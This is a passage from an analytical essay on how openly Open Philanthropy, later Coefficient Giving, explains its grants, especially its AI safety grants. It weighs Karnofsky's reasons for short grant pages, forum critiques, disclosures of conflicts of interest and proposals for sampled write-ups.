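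Vipul Naik, who keeps a public database of donations, objected that Karnofsky had drawn broad conclusions about openness from one way of practising it, and that Karnofsky's recent posts were too vague to argue with. As a rough test, Naik counted comments on eight posts by GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. The four he considered vague had 1, 1, 6 and 8 comments, and the four specific ones had 17, 14, 27 and 7. The count is weak evidence, because Naik chose the posts and another reader suspected that flawed or controversial posts attract the most comments. Karnofsky replied that he had described only his own experience. He said that the broader posts condensed views with many premises, to help readers find the points where they disagreed.

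His experience deserves some weight, as he was best placed to know what had changed his mind. But outsiders cannot check it, because the useful criticism mostly arrived in private and he published no tally. A simpler reason that comments on grant pages would rarely change a decision is that Open Philanthropy normally published the page after deciding on the grant. A comment could affect a renewal or the choice of the next grantee, but by then few people would remember where the idea had come from. In a 2024 discussion on the same forum, a commenter called DPiepgrass suggested publishing small pieces of analysis before each decision instead, so that readers could catch errors in time.

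### Premise 3: publication carries risks

The risks Karnofsky saw varied widely by field. In policy, opponents could use a write-up to anticipate a grantee's next move. In AI, he worried that some people would see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as obsessed with technology and overconfident. In 2017 he put more emphasis on reputation, which he had come to value because it affected hiring, staff retention and access to experts. He believed that many people look for things to quote in bad faith, and that many others form a first impression from such quotes and never correct it. Careless writing could also offend the knowledgeable people whose criticism he most wanted.

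Naik complained that Karnofsky kept alluding to these harms without giving a single example of Open Philanthropy suffering one. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy had "incurred few costs from public discourse" but was trying to avoid risks it perceived. He believed its public writing had helped its reputation on balance, and that less careful writing would have hurt it.

It would be unreasonable to expect a funder to suffer damage before it takes precautions. But this makes it very hard to test whether detailed write-ups are risky, since a shortage of harms could mean either that the precautions worked or that there was little danger to begin with. And if careful writing improves a funder's reputation, then in practice the risk mostly means spending more time on being careful.

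Elsewhere in the same thread, Karnofsky wrote that the content most likely to help readers had "fairly limited overlap" with the content that posed the biggest risks. If so, Open Philanthropy could have left out the risky parts and published most of what was useful, which further weakens the premise as a general reason for short pages. The case for withholding the reasons for a grant is strong when it funds a campaign with organised opponents, but much weaker when it funds a technical research group, where the reasons might be that the staff are talented and the approach is promising.

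Detailed write-ups can expose grantees to public criticism from their own funder. In 2014 Karnofsky feared that good organisations would avoid GiveWell if working with it was risky. He therefore let them comment on drafts and withdraw non-public information, and was reluctant to publish anything that made them highly uncomfortable. Open Philanthropy's harsh assessment of MIRI does not seem to have damaged their relationship, as MIRI called the criticisms reasonable and later accepted much larger grants. But this is one case, and any organisation that stayed away for fear of a bad write-up would leave no public trace.

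The old policy already allowed short pages when a grantee was uncomfortable with a detailed one. Other pages were short just to save time, so a short page did not reveal that a grant was sensitive. Open Philanthropy could therefore protect such grantees without making short pages the default.

### The 2024 dispute over unfair attacks

When Grilo called for longer write-ups in 2024, the most popular reply was about reputation. MathiasKB, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought them pretty good, predicted that if it published them all, somebody would find factual errors that a domain expert could have caught. Others would then accuse Open Philanthropy of irresponsible work and ask why it had not responded, and eventually someone would cite the episode as proof that the leaders of effective altruism were incompetent.

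MathiasKB thought that ideally every analysis would be public and readers would correct it, much as programmers fix open-source software. But readers expected too much, MathiasKB argued. All analyses contain some errors, and removing most of them would not be worth the staff time, so publication would work only if people could criticise mistakes without condemning whoever made them. Habryka, who had published rough grant evaluations for the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed.

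A commenter called cata thought this showed too little faith in the truth. GiveWell publishes its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets, and a popular magazine article had recently criticised details in them, but cata did not believe that GiveWell's audience thought any worse of it for that. The spreadsheets made cata take GiveWell's judgement much more seriously. David T added that GiveWell had revised its estimates many times after public feedback, had dropped whole programmes because of new evidence, and was still generally well regarded. If that is right, it also counts against the idea that outside comments rarely matter, at least for a funder that sets out its reasoning in numbers others can check.

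David T then cited a case where staying silent had not protected anyone. Open Philanthropy had funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. People argued fiercely about the grant before Open Philanthropy had published even a one-paragraph summary, and David T doubted that a price without an explanation had made anyone more confident in the decision.

GiveWell is an imperfect comparison, as David T acknowledged, because it exists to advise the public. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants also depend more on judgements about people and on speculative arguments, which are easier to ridicule and harder to defend with numbers. On the other hand, Grilo pointed out that Open Philanthropy's funding was unusually secure, since it came mainly from a billionaire who largely agreed with its strategy. Angry readers are therefore less of a threat to its budget,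 but this does not answer Karnofsky's concerns about hiring and access to experts.

Neither side had much evidence. MathiasKB described a plausible sequence of events that nobody had tested, while cata and David T relied on their impressions of how people see GiveWell. They were also partly arguing about different proposals. Grilo had asked for more than one paragraph on large grants, and another commenter, Jason, observed that there are many options between that and publishing internal analyses. Jason also expected errors in a five-paragraph summary to matter more often than errors in a 30-page document, because a short summary contains mainly the facts the decision depends on. A few paragraphs would also give hostile readers less to criticize.

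### Premise 4: explaining the big picture keeps most of the benefit

Karnofsky believed that Open Philanthropy could get "essentially this full set of benefits" by sharing a lot of its thinking without explaining each grant. He meant that people would understand how it thinks and why it makes its major choices, and that other philanthropists would get ideas to consider. He thought the website already did much of this through its annual self-evaluations, its page of notable lessons and its account of how it chose focus areas.

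The premise is nearly true by definition if the main benefit of openness is helping readers understand the big picture. In 2014, though, Karnofsky described another benefit that depends on detail. He doubted that any reader checked most of GiveWell's claims, but readers could pick a claim that seemed unlikely and click through to the reasoning and footnotes. Being able to make these spot-checks gave them, and people who relied on their endorsement, grounds to trust the rest. General posts cannot support this kind of trust by themselves. A reader who accepts the overall case for funding AI safety but wonders whether Open Philanthropy picks good grantees needs some individual grants to examine.

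Several readers of the 2017 post worried more about what other people would lose. One argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, it gains less from publishing while everyone else gains more. Another said that Open Philanthropy had saved them months of duplicated research, and a third started any new subject with its notes and short reviews. The third reader warned that without shared information, people would keep researching the same topics, and private networks would exclude competent people who did not know whom to ask.

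These readers said they found the detailed material useful, but they mostly praised Open Philanthropy's reviews of whole fields and its notes of conversations with experts, not its grant pages. Their testimonials are better evidence against cutting back on research reports than against shortening grant pages. Karnofsky had already decided to publish conversation notes more selectively, but he told the readers that he still strongly preferred to share useful content when he saw no significant downside.

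One commenter had recently received another foundation's internal grant write-ups and called them "a treasure trove of useful information". The foundation shared them only with a select group of like-minded foundations and refused permission to post them publicly, citing many of the same reasons as Karnofsky. Such an arrangement preserves much of the value for established funders, who can ask for the write-ups, but gives nothing to new donors or outside researchers.

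In 2024 David T listed further benefits of publishing the reasons for particular grants. Applicants would learn what Open Philanthropy was looking for and send fewer hopeless proposals. Other donors could decide to support the same organisations, which would bring more money to the causes Open Philanthropy favoured, and other foundations might copy its methods if they could see them applied. General statements of strategy can also help in these ways, but less than examples can, because many different grants fit the same strategy.

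Karnofsky's version of the premise included a plan to keep writing in detail about many representative grants. Readers could have learned a good deal from these examples, even though the funder would have chosen them. By February 2024, when most of the large grants in Grilo's count had a single paragraph, Open Philanthropy was publishing far fewer detailed examples than the argument had assumed.

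## What outsiders can check about AI safety grants

Outsiders can use a grant entry to trace where money for AI safety went. The entry rarely contains enough information to judge why the funder chose one recipient over another, and it includes nothing about personal ties that might have given the decision-makers a conflict of interest.

### Where the money went

Because the entries follow a standard format, outsiders can easily combine them. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that gathers the published grants of several funders connected with effective altruism, using a script that takes seconds to run. Within days, readers noticed that the smallest "grants" were errors in how the script read the data, and that the site had no grants from Coefficient Giving after September, although one of its funds listed newer ones. Foerster fixed both problems. Readers found the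 missing grants by comparing the site with Coefficient Giving's own pages, but this comparison cannot reveal grants that Coefficient Giving leaves off those pages.

Announcements elsewhere sometimes reveal grants that have no entry yet. In November 2026 the *ai safety funder bulletin* counted 232 entries for 2025, worth $409 million, in the two funds that make most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. It also noted three large grants that Coefficient Giving had announced in 2026 but not yet entered: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to about as much as all 75 grants that the Navigating Transformative AI fund listed for 2026. Coefficient Giving may simply be late in entering them.

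The figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants that year. The Navigating Transformative AI fund lists only 189 grants for 2025, in all areas of its work. Some entries combine several grants and some technical grants may be in another fund, so an outsider can't tell whether any are missing.

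Nobody outside Open Philanthropy seems to know how much it gives in unpublished grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of giving connected with effective altruism, thought that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of the organisation's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. That estimate includes grants that were merely late to be published, and grants in fields other than AI. *Historical EA funding data* first reported a steady decline in total giving since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after adding more funders and allowing for Open Philanthropy's missing grants.

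Moskovitz also funds AI safety in ways that Coefficient Giving's database doesn't cover. In 2026 he joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another grantmaker, and agreed to provide $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round. SFF publishes how much each of them is giving. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, SFF withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing it because it had learned of public statements by the grantee. Publishing even the basic facts can therefore matter if it prompts someone to re-examine a recipient.

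### Why the funder chose a grant

The lack of stated reasons matters more when one funder dominates. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the roughly $566 million that the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% of $1.85 billion in 2026 because other funders are growing quickly. Both percentages are rough because some money passes through two funders, and they leave out Coefficient Giving's influence as an adviser. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff are advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give.

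*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. A researcher they turn down may have no other funder to apply to. If they share a mistaken view about which research is promising, valuable work may go unfunded without anyone ever finding out.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, stopped operating in 2025 after five of the main AI safety funders declined to support it. Its leader published the rejection email from Open Philanthropy. In it, staff praised the group's policy thinking but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes" and lobbying record. They wrote that the group did not clear their "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations, but did not explain where the bar was or how other groups compared. The leader also looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers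 at the five funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants at a mainstream foundation, where staff often score applications against published criteria.

The leader had an obvious stake in the matter. Scoring is also easier in homelessness services, the leader's previous field, than in AI policy. A funder can count the people housed, but it may take many years to learn whether an AI policy grant helped. Detailed write-ups would not have explained this rejection, because Open Philanthropy only ever wrote them for grants it made, but they would have let the group see what successful applicants had that it lacked.

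Oliver Habryka, of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be obviously safe for Good Ventures' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

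In the online discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a commenter pointed out that Moskovitz had called this kind of explanation too narrow. Moskovitz also mentioned limits on energy, attention and political influence, and a sense of responsibility for what grantees do. But he declined to explain specific decisions because, he said, critics treated any additional information as something more to attack: "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." He was discussing Good Ventures' withdrawal from certain fields, not the format of grant pages, though the reasoning would apply to both.

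A list of grants cannot show what a funder refuses to consider. In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance, posted clarifications about its funding in *lukeprog's quick takes*. A reader noticed that the post did not mention Good Ventures and asked whether Good Ventures was closed to right-of-centre policy work. The reader accepted that donors follow their values, but thought such an important funder should be open about its exclusions so people could plan their careers and other donors could fill the gap. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, that Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors, and that good opportunities were scarcer than money.

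Since then, Coefficient Giving has told prospective donors that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. Stating an exclusion like this takes one sentence and helps many applicants at once, so the time and effort needed to write up individual grants is not a reason to leave it out.

Readers can infer a little about a funder's reasons from the pattern of its grants. One commenter on the podcast read roughly four years of grants and was reassured to find many good ones, but then noticed that nearly all those that might help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. Another reader could review the same grants and disagree, but neither could learn from the entries why the pattern had changed.

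Doubts about a decision are much easier to check later if they were published. When Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farm animal welfare work in 2015, it wrote publicly that he might not have enough experience. Berger recalled this in the 2026 letter to show how well the hire had turned out.

### Whether anyone had a conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default in August 2017, five months after it announced its grant to OpenAI. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organization's views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy also removed most old disclosures, keeping a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant.

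Privacy is a serious reason for removing disclosures, particularly those that would reveal a romantic relationship. But Open Philanthropy could have protected privacy by describing ties in general terms, such as "a close personal relationship", without naming anyone. The removals also made the older record harder to interpret. A page from 2016 may lack a disclosure because there was nothing to disclose or because Open Philanthropy deleted it.

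Open Philanthropy still has internal rules on conflicts of interest. According to its published summary, each grant investigator has to keep a list of potentially relevant ties, including relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides which conflicts require action. The investigator may have to tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation. The choice depends partly on how serious the conflict is and whether another suitable reviewer is available, and one could be hard to find in a field with so few grantmakers.

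These rules seem sensible, and Open Philanthropy argued that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it refused every grant with a personal connection. But outsiders can check only that the rules exist. The summary contains no figures on how often investigators withdraw, and grant entries don't record whether anyone withdrew.

Coefficient Giving still makes some disclosures voluntarily. In a footnote to the 2026 letter, Berger mentioned that his wife had become a research manager in December at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019. The database entries for grants to MATS don't mention this.

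Coefficient Giving has been more open about financial interests. In October 2026, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) so that they have no financial interest in companies their AI policy grants might affect. AMF also has a page about the arrangement, which gives outsiders a second source.

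### How critics used the OpenAI page

The page on the $30 million grant to OpenAI is among the pages that kept their disclosures, and critics have relied on it ever since. In April 2017, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would do harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, OpenAI would push DeepMind into a race and make both less careful. If it didn't, OpenAI would draw money and talent away from people working on the actual problem. Because Open Philanthropy had justified the grant mainly by the partnership, Hoffman could add that it would use up Karnofsky's time.

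Commenters replied that several other companies were already doing similar research, and that DeepMind's victories at Go had done far more to start a race. Hoffman conceded that DeepMind might be less dominant than he had thought, but noted that Open Philanthropy seemed to share his impression. He could say so because Open Philanthropy had published its view of the field along with the grant.

Readers debated Open Philanthropy's page on the OpenAI grant again in 2023, after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. One critic quoted the disclosure of Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI researchers and called for independent people to re-examine other decisions by those involved. A defender of the grant replied by quoting the passage on the partnership. Another reader found a nearby sentence in which Open Philanthropy said it also expected general support for OpenAI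 to be beneficial. The critic then reread a paragraph on distributing AI widely and withdrew one of the accusations.

The page corrected some misunderstandings on both sides, but it did not settle whether the grant was a mistake or show what would have happened without the money. In a separate discussion, one commenter had looked back at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of funding sooner, and that there was practically no chance it would have failed to start, but other participants had to take this on trust.

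### Whether the funder owes the public an explanation

A common reply to these complaints is that Open Philanthropy answered to its donors, not to the public. In a forum discussion of its criminal justice grants, one critic largely accepted this argument after learning that Open Philanthropy did not raise money from ordinary donors.

Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its total, and expanded its partnerships team from two people to ten. It is looking for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. These donors can presumably ask for private briefings, so Coefficient Giving has no duty to publish for their sake. But a donor at the lower end of that range has much less influence than Good Ventures and probably less time to question staff. Published reasons for a grant would let that donor get a second opinion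 from outside experts. Coefficient Giving is becoming more like GiveWell in this respect, although it still doesn't seek small donations from the public.

The reply also leaves out the researchers and other funders who could use Coefficient Giving's reasons for its grants. Coefficient Giving wants AI safety work to succeed, so it has a motive to help them even if it owes them nothing.

### Cheaper ways to explain grants

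In the 2024 discussion under Grilo's post, a commenter named Jason suggested writing up a random tenth of grants, chosen after the funder had made its decisions. Staff would not know in advance which grants would be written up, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them. Grilo guessed that this would provide more than half the value of writing up every grant.

Suppose a write-up takes ten hours, an assumed figure that includes the time to agree the wording with the grantee. Writing up all 232 of the AI safety grants listed for 2025 would take 2,320 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Writing up 23 of them would take 230 hours, or a little over five hours a year for each of the 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. AI tools may reduce the time further. Staff have begun using them for grant write-ups, according to Berger's letter, though they would still have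 to consult the grantee.

If readers found no serious fault in any of the 23 sampled write-ups, they could also be 95% confident that no more than about 12% of the 232 grants had one. This assumes that a fault would be visible in the write-up and that the sample was drawn at random. Coefficient Giving could show that the draw was random by using a public source of random numbers.

A simple draw would have a 90% chance of missing any given grant, even the largest, so Grilo proposed making each grant's chance of selection proportional to its size. Jason worried that staff would then know which grants were unlikely to be selected, and preferred something between equal and proportional odds. It would be simpler to write up every grant above a certain size and sample the rest. Jason particularly wanted to see small and medium grants because of concerns about conflicts of interest, so staff would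 need to explain in the write-ups how they had handled any conflicts.

Publishing applications would require even less writing. Manifund's applicants post theirs publicly. Its representative in the discussion estimated that an application contains about 70% of the context the grantmaker has, and that at least 80% of applications connected with effective altruism would be suitable for publication. Public records also make it easier to review past grants. For *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund had an AI tool rank its past grants by how well they had turned out, and used the results to help choose its "top hits". Manifund was promoting its own programme, but anyone else can search the same records for grants that turned out less well.

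Bollard has reported that Open Philanthropy used to publish grantees' applications by default, with their permission, but found that grantees became less willing to share information or had to write a second version for the public. The meat industry also used the *Guardian*'s published proposal for journalism about factory farming as evidence that the newspaper was biased and interested only in the money. Karnofsky's account of the risks lacked concrete examples of this kind. Bollard also doubted that many people would read longer write-ups, but said he would probably consider them worthwhile if they could improve many individuals' donations.

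His experience deserves more weight than Manifund's estimate because it comes from the same funder and describes what its applicants did. Manifund's applicants know their proposals will be public, and those with something sensitive to say can apply elsewhere. But his grantees face an organised industry, which most technical AI safety researchers do not. An application also gives only the applicant's side, so readers would still need a few sentences from the grant investigator to learn why the funder agreed or what it was worried about.
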